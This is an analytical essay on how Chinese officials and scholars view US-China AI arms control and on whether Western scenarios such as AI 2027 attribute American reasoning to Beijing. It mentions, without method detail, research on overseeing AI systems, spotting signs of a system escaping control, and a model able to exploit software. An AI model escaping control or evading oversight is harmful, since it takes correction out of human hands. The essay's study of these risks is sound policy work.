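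Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) are less hopeful about military AI. In *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, they expect none of the three competing approaches to win in the near future. Some governments and campaigners want to copy past arms control, some want to ban autonomous weapons outright, and others want rules about how the technology develops.

### Arms control as a contest

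Zhu Rongsheng, the lead author of that article, takes a more suspicious view in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023), written with Su Shi. The two write that developed countries in America and Europe treat "soft rules" for military AI as a tool for building their own advantage. Soft rules are principles without legal force, like those in the declaration that Washington launched at The Hague in 2023. Their article appeared in a series from Xiao's centre at Tsinghua, so the centre includes both people who favour dialogue with the Americans and people who distrust American rules, and the same person can hold both views.

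According to McGuire, leading strategists in the PLA, China's army, hold a harsher version of this view. They call arms control a "struggle" in which the strongest countries defend their lead. They also blame part of the Soviet Union's decline on what Moscow gave up in talks with the Americans, which they say left it strategically weaker. McGuire does not name the strategists or their publications, so his readers cannot tell whether these are recent doctrine or old opinions, or what the strategists recommended instead. The claim also supports his case for pressure from Washington. Still, the view he describes resembles what Zhu and Su Shi wrote about soft rules.

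In Communist Party vocabulary, "struggle" can be a way of negotiating. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the research arm of the Ministry of State Security, published a report on relations with the United States. In *Lost in Translation*, Garcia (2026), who teaches at the US Army War College, compared the report's English and Chinese versions. The English version has "struggle as a tool for cooperation and stability", while the Chinese version refers to seeking cooperation and stability through struggle. Garcia explains that in this tradition a government keeps struggling while it cooperates, because struggle is how it gets acceptable terms. A strategist who calls arms control a struggle might therefore sign a treaty, but would expect each clause to favour one side.

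CICIR's analysts are also optimistic about China's position. They describe relations with the United States as a "strategic stalemate", Mao Zedong's 1938 term for the middle phase of a long war, in which the weaker side can no longer lose quickly and uses the time to grow stronger. They think this stalemate has deepened since the trade dispute of the late 2010s, and that the balance of economic, scientific and military strength has moved in China's favour. An official who accepted this would not have the fear of falling behind that leads China to a deal in Plan A. He might still want an agreement that slowed the Americans, since a long pause is what the weaker side wants in Mao's middle phase. But CICIR was assessing the whole relationship, and an official could believe that China was gaining overall while losing ground in AI.

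Some scholars recommend arming and negotiating at the same time. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike and an arms race more likely. They want China to improve its ability to fight with AI and also to promote a global framework for governing military AI. Jiang works at Fudan, as do the scholars who recommend patient dialogue. A commentary on China-US Focus, a website that publishes Chinese and American views of the relationship, predicts that neither China nor the United States will be willing to look weak in military AI, because each fears falling behind and feels pressured by the other's new deployments.

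### What American visitors heard in spring 2026

Three American specialists tested these attitudes on a six-day trip to Shanghai and Beijing in late April, shortly before the May summit. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip. They spoke about loss of control over AI at two conferences, one of them at Fudan, and in private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now leads an advocacy group called the AI Policy Network, argued for restraint, drawing on Confucian and Western philosophy. Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to oversee AI systems that are too complex for people to supervise alone. Steven Kelly, a former White House official, presented a method adapted from intelligence work for spotting early signs that a system is escaping control. The three concluded that there was a basis for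 structured dialogue.

Beall also wrote in a Townhall opinion article, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, that every Chinese specialist he met knew the American measures against China by name, and some bills by sponsor. They complained first about export controls, then about restrictions on renting computing power, and then about the blacklisting of Chinese companies. After that, they asked for a shift in the conversation from competition to managing risk.

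Beall took the complaints as proof that American pressure was working. He may be right, since people rarely memorise a bill's sponsors unless it hurts them. But people who all raise the same complaints in the same order may also be following an official line. Their request to talk about risk instead of competition would equally suit a government frightened of AI and one that mainly wanted the restrictions lifted.

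In Beijing, Beall remarked that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to develop nuclear coordination. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," his Chinese counterpart replied. Beall does not identify the counterpart, who may have been joking. But the reply is close to the argument that McGuire attributes to PLA strategists. American advocates of a deal with China, by contrast, often cite the Cold War treaties as an encouraging precedent.

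### The Soviet lesson

Chinese scholars disagree about what the Soviet experience teaches, and Zhao Xuegong's *核武器与冷战时期美国对苏联的政策* (2021) supports both sides. Zhao, a historian at Nankai University, writes that Washington repeatedly used its nuclear weapons to press Moscow for political and diplomatic concessions. In his account, this pressure eventually led to limits, but only after the arms race that followed had taken both countries to the edge of nuclear war and their leaders had recognised that limiting it was vital to both.

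Wu Riqiang, a security specialist at Renmin University in Beijing, makes the most detailed Chinese case for learning from the treaties. In *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition*, he concludes that regular dialogue and openness about military modernisation build confidence and prevent miscalculation. He thinks China will probably have to join some form of arms control before long. He notes that it has never held bilateral negotiations like those between the Americans and the Soviets, and he wants Chinese officials to study those negotiations as preparation.

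Wu's study is as unsentimental as the military view. He writes that one purpose of arms control is to restrict the opponent's forces, protect your own, and steer the competition towards areas where you are stronger. His main example is the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles, which American negotiators tried to restrict in one treaty after another. The second strategic arms treaty set nested limits that allowed Moscow to replace land-based missiles with submarine-launched ones, but not the reverse.

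Wu also describes how the United States used inspection demands in its first strategic arms talks with Moscow. After the talks had begun, Nixon administration officials drew up four possible plans, and Henry Kissinger preferred a modest one. To satisfy Americans who wanted disarmament, he suggested that Nixon first propose more ambitious plans with on-site inspections, which he knew Moscow would never accept. The Soviet negotiators refused, as he expected, and the two sides settled on his preferred option. A Chinese official who has read Wu's account could suspect that an American demand to inspect data centres was also designed to be refused.

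If Chinese negotiators followed Wu's advice, they would try to restrict the Americans' greatest strength, which in AI is compute. A cap on training compute would appeal to them if it were low enough to make the American surplus useless but high enough for Chinese companies to keep working. The scenarios present such a cap as a sacrifice by both countries.

Western scholarship on Cold War arms control gives some support to the suspicious reading. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, examines the talks that led to the START I treaty of 1991. Washington and Moscow both said they wanted strategic stability but meant different things by it. The article finds that the treaty, usually seen as a compromise, was a victory for Washington's version and tipped the nuclear balance against Moscow.

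But an unequal treaty need not be fatal to the country that signs it. Mikhail Gorbachev signed START I in July 1991, less than five months before the Soviet Union broke up, and it did not take effect until 1994, so it can hardly have caused the collapse. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required Moscow to destroy more than twice as many missiles as Washington, but a stagnant economy and nationalist movements in the Soviet republics did far more damage than the loss of those missiles. In a December 2012 speech that later leaked, Xi attributed the collapse to wavering ideals and the Soviet party's loss of control over the army, not to arms control.

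Even the weaker version of the lesson is a problem for the scenarios. Gorbachev is the best historical example of the kind of leader the scenarios require. He led the side that was falling behind, was frightened of the weapons, and made concessions that surprised the Americans. But Chinese officials have spent three decades studying him as a warning, so an adviser who urged Xi to accept limits would have to explain why China's case was different.

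### When Washington asks for guardrails

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in Track II talks, reports that some Chinese observers think Washington's approach depends on the size of its lead in a technology. In their view, Washington asks for negotiations and guardrails to constrain its rivals when its lead is small, and relies on pressure and restrictions when its lead is overwhelming. They believe its aim in both cases is to stop others from getting a technology it already has.

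Anyone who believes this will treat an American offer as good news about the race. The invented figures used earlier for racing and for a parity deal show how much that could matter. Suppose that Beijing thinks China is equally likely to be a close rival, with a 60% chance of overtaking, or a distant one, with a 20% chance. Averaged over the two cases, racing is worth 0.36 and parity 0.49, so Beijing prefers the deal by 0.13. Now suppose that Beijing expects Washington to offer a deal to a close rival 80% of the time and to a distant one 20% of the time. When an offer arrives, the chance that China is a close rival rises from 50% to 80%:

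- Racing becomes worth 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.468.
- Parity becomes worth 0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.532.

Beijing still prefers the deal, but only by 0.064. The American offer has halved the attraction of accepting it.

The historical record only partly fits the pattern. The United States began formal talks on strategic missiles as the Soviet Union was drawing level, which fits. But Washington offered the Baruch Plan in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In AI, Washington has pursued talks and restrictions at the same time. The Biden administration held the Geneva talks while restricting chips, and the Trump administration proposed an incident channel while closing loopholes.

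The events of spring 2026 also have more than one explanation. Geopolitechs connects Washington's new interest in talks with estimates that China was only six to twelve months behind Anthropic's Mythos. If American regulators began to review such models before release, Chinese companies would catch up unless Beijing did the same, and criminals could get equivalent models from China. That supports the Chinese argument, but Mythos itself alarmed American officials because it could find and exploit software weaknesses, which would have been a reason for alarm even if China had been years behind.

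The argument is most damaging to McGuire's plan to widen the American lead, which he promises will bring productive talks. A Chinese official who believed in the pattern would expect a wider lead to bring more pressure and fewer talks. Beall's proposal has a similar weakness. He wants the two countries to cooperate on a narrow set of dangers, such as runaway AI, while the United States competes without restraint on everything else and tightens its export controls. Chinese readers could see the cooperation as the guardrails and the rest as the pressure.

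The Track II participants raised other doubts. Some asked why the United States, which has no comprehensive federal law on AI, should lead a conversation about safety, and thought it should regulate its own companies first. Some worried that joint testing would let American intelligence study Chinese companies. They would probably regard any inspection of a model's weights, code and training data as crossing a red line, but they recognised that promises would be hard to check without such access. Others feared that a later American government could use China's concessions against it by presenting the records of an agreement as evidence that China had violated its terms.

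### How Chinese media retold *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April 2025, gave Chinese writers a chance to respond directly to an American account of their government. Researchers who searched Chinese platforms that month analysed nine items, mostly from 4 to 7 April: an article on mainstream news sites, a thread on the question-and-answer forum Zhihu, two videos and five blog posts. The sample is small and uneven, and several writers probably copied from one another, since they gave the same wrong page count for the scenario, 76 instead of 71.

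The mainstream article, by the technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), appeared on WeChat and then on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline included the automation of programming and the rise of the fictional Agent-4 but left out everything about China. In the scenario, Beijing pools its companies' research, steals an American model and asks for a treaty. A Bilibili account posted 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast with two of the scenario's authors. The excerpt ended before the discussion of the race with China, and the account had not posted the rest. Another video included most of the early events in China but skipped the later protests against the Communist Party.

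Writers with smaller audiences discussed the scenario more freely. A post on the programming site Juejin called it science fiction and then retold the plot faithfully, including the theft and Taiwan, but only 24 people had read the post two weeks later. The blogger Liu Wei covered the theft and the secret bargain between the two countries' AIs, and called China by the nickname "East Big" (东大). He used a foreign blogging platform and may not live in China. Liu Pangpang, a columnist on Tencent News, kept the scenario's line about China waking up to AI in mid-2026 and jokingly asked whether it hadn't already done so.

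The Zhihu thread had about 155,000 views and more than 36 answers. Many contributors complained that the scenario was biased against China and cast it as the villain. Some suspected that it was written to influence American policy, and others thought that it misjudged how hard it is to align AI or underestimated the danger of closed, secret development. One user was also critical but took the forecast more seriously than the others because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had been accurate.

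The omissions are weaker evidence about the leadership than they seem. The English website stayed accessible in China without special software, although the story includes a coup against the party. Chinese censors worry most about material that could mobilise large numbers of people, and few people were reading about *AI 2027*. The authors or editors probably removed the sensitive parts themselves, and nobody outside knows whether an official told them to. Censors were not consistently blocking such forecasts in April 2025, and if they later began to, it might mean that Beijing had started to treat the race to superintelligence as a security matter.

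### How close these voices are to the leadership

Chinese experts write within limits that the party sets. Logogram explains that sensible experts keep quiet about beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that prominent figures sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. Experts have more freedom on subjects where the leadership has not yet decided its position. A scholar's warning about superintelligence therefore shows that the party tolerates it. When most published scholars favour dialogue, it may mean only that dialogue is official policy.

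Foreign readers may also reasonably suspect that the warnings in Zeng's speech at the United Nations and Xiao's English-language article are meant for them. This does not explain well what Huang, Zhou and Zhang say, because they mostly addressed Chinese audiences and nobody promoted their speeches abroad, though some of them may want to look farsighted to their colleagues. When an institution publishes in both Chinese and English, comparing the texts helps, as it did with CICIR's report.

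| Voice | Known link to the leadership | What the link shows |
|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Belongs to the Ministry of State Security and writes for the party's top foreign policy commission | Its assessments probably reach senior officials |
| Wu Riqiang | Published in a journal that the Foreign Ministry supervises, according to CSIS, an American think tank | The ministry tolerates the argument |
| Xue Lan | Advises the State Council | He has access, but his advice is private |
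| Andrew Yao | Received a public letter of praise from Xi in June 2024 | He has high standing as a scientist and teacher |
| Fudan's researchers | None known | They know what a university can safely publish |
| Beall's counterpart | Unknown | One person's opinion |

CICIR's closeness to power does not make its words official policy either. In the weeks after the May summit, Garcia found no mention of a "strategic stalemate" in Foreign Ministry statements or in Xi's public remarks. He thinks the security services use the phrase in their own analysis. Diplomats may see the relationship differently, or they may share the view but avoid the phrase in front of foreigners.

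The analysts with the best access to the leadership write mainly about national strength. The scientists who fear superintelligence mostly have prestige rather than access, except for Xue. When those scientists have persuaded the government to do something, as with the 2025 safety association, no ministry has lost power as a result. Americans who meet Zeng or Yao at a conference will hear sincere support for limits on AI, but the officials who would have to approve such limits may be reading CICIR's work instead.

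## Whether the scenarios attribute American reasoning to Beijing

Most of the Chinese views available to foreigners come from people who don't make the decisions, so scenario writers have to guess at much of Beijing's thinking. The easiest way to guess is to assume that Chinese leaders reason as the writers themselves would. This error is called mirror-imaging, and intelligence agencies teach new analysts to avoid it.

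### What counts as mirror-imaging

Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, gives the standard definition of mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). It means filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances. In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts dismissed it because they saw no enemy against which South Africa could effectively use a bomb, but the country went on to build six.

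Heuer accepts that analysts sometimes have to use the method because they have nothing else to go on, but he says they should never put much confidence in the result.

Assuming that a government is rational is different from mirror-imaging. A rational government picks means that suit its aims, given what it believes. An analyst who mirror-images also assumes that the government shares the analyst's own aims and beliefs. An analyst can treat Xi as perfectly rational and still be wrong about him, by assuming he shares a Californian engineer's opinion of what superintelligence would do.

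Chinese and American leaders do sometimes express the same view. In 2024, both said that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a scenario in which both hold that view has a basis in their statements.

The opposite error is to treat the other side as alien or uniquely hostile. An analyst who makes this error might attribute American spying to circumstances and Chinese spying to national character. People who accuse others of mirror-imaging can easily make it themselves, as a group of American experts did in 1976.

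### Soviet missiles in Cuba

On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies issued an estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. On 14 October a spy plane photographed the missile sites. Sherman Kent, who ran the office responsible for the estimate, defended it in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had reasoned that Moscow would not take the risk, because Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must know that Americans were furious about a communist Cuba.

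Smith (2007) points out in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody seems to have checked whether Moscow actually knew how Americans felt. Kent was well aware of mirror-imaging. His first rule was to see the world through the opponent's eyes, and he compared critics who recommended this to people who tell pastry cooks about flour. But in Smith's view, Kent's analysts still imagined the Soviet leader as a Western rational actor.

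Khrushchev feared that the United States would invade Cuba and calculated that it would not dare to once the missiles were working. The plan was rational but depended on a mistaken belief about Washington. Kent wrote that his office missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He had assumed that Khrushchev understood America as well as an American would. Plan A similarly assumes that Chinese leaders will share its view that a gap of a few months in AI could be fatal.

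### India's nuclear tests

India's nuclear tests of May 1998 surprised Washington, although the new ruling party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), had campaigned on making India a nuclear power. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure for the CIA, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". American officials had assumed that the BJP would quietly drop its platform once in office, as Western politicians do. They also could not see why India would give up economic benefits to test. But the BJP's previous government had lasted only 13 days, and this time its leaders were in a hurry. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* blames both intelligence analysts and policy officials throughout the government.

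Mirror-imaging was only part of the problem. Indian officials had assured the Americans that India would not test, and engineers hid the preparations. Jeremiah thought American failings and Indian secrecy had contributed about equally.

The case is a reason to take a government's published programme seriously. China's leaders have published a plan to spread AI through the economy, and a writer whose scenario shows them secretly pursuing superintelligence needs a reason to disregard that plan. But the case also shows that officials can lie about a strategic programme, so a Chinese diplomat's denial of such a project would not prove that none exists.

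### Team B

In 1976 the CIA let a group of outside experts, known as Team B and led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* summarises Team B's main charge, that official analysts assumed Soviet leaders were as appalled by nuclear war as American leaders and therefore wanted above all to prevent it. The *Recommendations of Team 'B'* begin with ways to stop analysts from viewing Soviet motives in American terms.

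Team B then overestimated Soviet strength. It expected Moscow to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. An analyst who is sure that an opponent is hostile and deceitful can also see missing evidence as confirmation. Team B's members found no sign that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that Moscow might already have secretly deployed one.

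The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* accepts that Team B made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But the committee found that the team on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of writing new ones. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) includes a more favorable introduction to excerpts from Team B's report. It credits the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and warns that American analysts still make some of the errors the report identified.

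Team B may have been right that analysts were mirror-imaging, but still wrong about the Soviet Union. A conclusion based on mirror-imaging lacks support, but it could still be true. Team B assumed that the truth must be more alarming. In the case of AI it could be less alarming, since Chinese leaders who do not think like Americans might care less about the race to superintelligence.

### A test, and four choices it can be used on

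A motive that a scenario gives Beijing is a mirror image of American reasoning if its only support is that an American would feel that way in Beijing's position. Such a motive may still turn out to be true. A motive supported by Chinese documents, conduct or institutions is not a mirror image, though it may be mistaken.

There is good Chinese evidence that Beijing could run a Manhattan Project for AI. China built its first atomic bomb, hydrogen bomb and satellite through state crash programmes that officials still celebrate, and Xi has called for nationwide mobilisation in AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues also give their General Secretary some un-American views, including a wish to avoid "American post-industrial decadence". The evidence is much weaker for his decision to launch such a project, because the story offers no sign that hawks in the real party were pressing for one. According to a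 note beside the passage, the party had already been trying seriously to speed up its semiconductor industry, which suggests that the real national project was in chips. The best-known official proposal for an AI Manhattan Project came from a US congressional commission on China, which recommended in November 2024 that Congress fund one.

In *AI 2027* both governments centralise AI in order to win, but only the Americans hesitate over the damage nationalisation might do. The scenario gives China a motive of its own, because a shortage of chips is a real Chinese problem. Giving Beijing no doubts about nationalisation is closer to overstating how differently it reasons than to mirror-imaging. Scher and Thiergart treat the two countries more evenly, imagining that major AI projects will involve the state. They present this as a framing choice for their study of verification, not as a forecast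 of Chinese policy.

AI 2027 fails most clearly when it has Chinese leaders race because they believe in superintelligence. In its first passage about China, the Communist Party is "starting to feel the AGI". The phrase was a slogan of OpenAI's chief scientist, and the scenario links it to a news article about him. The line is a joke, but the story does give Chinese leaders a belief that was common in a few American companies. As late as July 2026, Xi was publicly comparing AI to the steam engine. The first substantial official evidence for the belief is a warning about recursive self-improvement that the standards committee TC260 published in September 2026, 17 months after the scenario.

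The belief in an intelligence explosion also matters more than the other three choices, because China's motive for a deal depends on it in both stories. This makes it a linchpin assumption, one that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Heuer advises analysts to find such assumptions and try to disprove them.

McGuire's idea that an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis might make Beijing cooperate is based on how the 1962 crisis changed American and Soviet behaviour. China's own crises have had different results. In March 1996, while China was firing missiles into the sea near Taiwan, Washington sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Beijing responded by buying Russian destroyers and speeding up its military modernisation. It also agreed to a presidential hotline in 1997 and to regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, but it accepted no limits on its weapons. In February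 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Those scares all came from a rival. The SARS epidemic of 2002–03 is a better guide to how Beijing might react to a dangerous technology, because the danger came from inside China and threatened everyone. Beijing dismissed its health minister and built a national system for reporting infectious diseases. If it reacted to an AI accident the same way, it would tighten control over Chinese companies first and might never ask Washington for a treaty.

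### The defence from shared incentives

Scenario writers can reply that they are reasoning from China's position and that nationality has little to do with it. One of Plan A's authors says that, as a general rule, the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. Some political scientists also give nationality little weight. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that competition makes states more alike, because those that fail to copy successful rivals suffer for it. The Soviet Union and then China built atomic bombs after the United States did, despite having very different political systems. Chinese leaders will presumably notice if AI begins to transform research and warfare.

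Kokotajlo and colleagues also did more than imagine themselves in Beijing's position. They describe extensive background research, expert interviews and extrapolation from trends, and they invited people who disagree with them to write their own scenarios.

The defence is sound but incomplete, because incentives affect only the people who recognise them. Kent wrote that an analyst can usually predict a foreign leader who is sane, discusses the decision with others, understands his country's interests and is well informed. Khrushchev was not well informed. American officials made a similar mistake in 1941, before Japan, the weaker state, attacked the United States. According to Heuer, they believed that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs because it recognised American military superiority.

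So the defence works best for dangers that both governments can observe. China's security minister, for example, has named Mythos as a threat to Chinese infrastructure, so writers don't have to invent that fear. Experts dispute, even in the United States, whether a short lead could become permanent, and the defence is weakest on that claim. A Chinese leader could look at the same evidence as the AI Futures Project and reasonably reach a different conclusion.

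### Is the race story accurate, or does it make itself true?

If Americans wrongly believe that China is racing towards superintelligence, they may start a race by acting on that belief. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University examined this danger in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the risks of a real race from the risks of talking about one, and argued that talk alone could make cooperation harder and encourage developers to neglect safety. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh found little evidence that Beijing was pursuing superintelligence as a national goal, and worried that American claims to the contrary would push it to do so.

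The United States has raced before against opponents who had barely started. Scientists there urged the government to build an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would have one first, but Germany had given up on a full-scale effort by 1942. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. By then Washington was already building far more, and Moscow later built up its own force in response.

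A small invented example shows how a misjudgement can have this effect. Suppose that each government values the outcomes as follows:

- Both hold back: 4.
- It races while the other holds back: 3.
- Both race: 2.
- It holds back while the other races: 0.

If *p* is the chance that the other side will hold back, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose that the chance of China racing is 20%, but American analysts, reasoning from what they would do, put it at 40%. At the true figure, holding back would be worth 3.2 to Washington and racing 2.8. At the analysts' figure, holding back seems to be worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so Washington races. Beijing sees this and races too, since racing is then worth 2 and holding back 0, and this makes the analysts appear to have been right.

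The opposite mistake is also harmful in this example, because Washington gets nothing if it holds back when China is already racing. Scepticism about the race story is therefore no safer than belief in it, unless the evidence supports the scepticism.

Events since 2022 only partly fit the theory. American chip restrictions have made Beijing more determined to make its own chips, and Beijing now restricts foreign travel by leading AI researchers, but neither amounts to a crash programme for superintelligence. *AI 2027* has probably done little to provoke Beijing, because the most widely distributed Chinese retellings left out the chapters about China. It is more likely to have influenced Washington, where the vice president has read it.

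### What scenario writers could do differently

The easiest improvement would be to use Chinese-language sources and say which claims rest on them. Translations can mislead on the points that matter, as the English version of Xi's sentence about the speed of AI shows. Scenario writers could also label each Chinese decision as based on Chinese evidence, a historical comparison or their own judgement. Readers could then see how much of Beijing's behaviour in the scenario depends on the writers' judgement.

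*AI 2027*, which has five authors, would also have benefited from a Chinese co-author who knew the system from inside. Such a person might have asked which ministry would run the merged project, or why the leader would trust the hawks. Finding one would be hard, because nobody living in China could safely put their name to a story in which a coup removes the party. Writers could instead ask for anonymous comments, or pay Chinese specialists abroad to write a competing version of Beijing's decisions.

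Scenarios by Chinese authors would not necessarily be accurate. Kent recalled an intelligence service that recruited former Communists to imitate the Kremlin's staff. The team soon produced flawless Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored them. A Chinese computer scientist in California could be just as far from Xi's thinking, and might share more assumptions with the American authors than with officials in Beijing.

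Reviewers who disagree with the writers would help too. Heuer describes a CIA unit that had three analysts from other branches read each report, because close colleagues tend to share a mindset. For a scenario about China, the most useful reader would be a specialist in Chinese politics who doubts that superintelligence is near. That specialist could also play China in the war games, since Heuer thinks people gain a new perspective only by acting out a role.

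Analysts need more than the intention to consider other points of view. Jeremiah expected some CIA analysts to say they had already done so on India, although they had reached the same answer for a decade. Smith recommends a structured technique such as the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts set out several explanations and look for evidence against each. In China's case, Beijing has turned down hundreds of thousands of H200 chips and lets its best companies give away their models, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would hardly do. But its standards committee has also warned about AI that improves itself, and there would be no need for that warning if the government were interested only in economic growth.

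Writers could also publish a second branch in which Beijing has the same chips and spies but does not believe in an intelligence explosion. Readers could then see whether China's decision to sign the deal depends on that belief, which may matter less than it seems to.

More research on chips and power stations will not make up for this. Heuer reports an experiment in which eight experienced racing handicappers predicted the results of 40 past horse races, first with five pieces of information about each horse, then with 10, 20 and 40. Their average accuracy did not improve with more information, but their confidence rose at each step. *AI 2027* gives the electricity supply of China's secret data centre in gigawatts, and such figures make the story more convincing, including its claims about what the General Secretary wants.

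The dates in a scenario are more useful, because they let writers find out they were wrong. Heuer cites a study of five surprise attacks. In each, analysts kept a general belief about the enemy despite specific reports that contradicted it. Mid-2026 passed without any public sign of the merger that *AI 2027* predicted, and its writers could treat that as a report of this kind. They could also say in advance what they would expect to see by the end of 2027 if Beijing were not racing.
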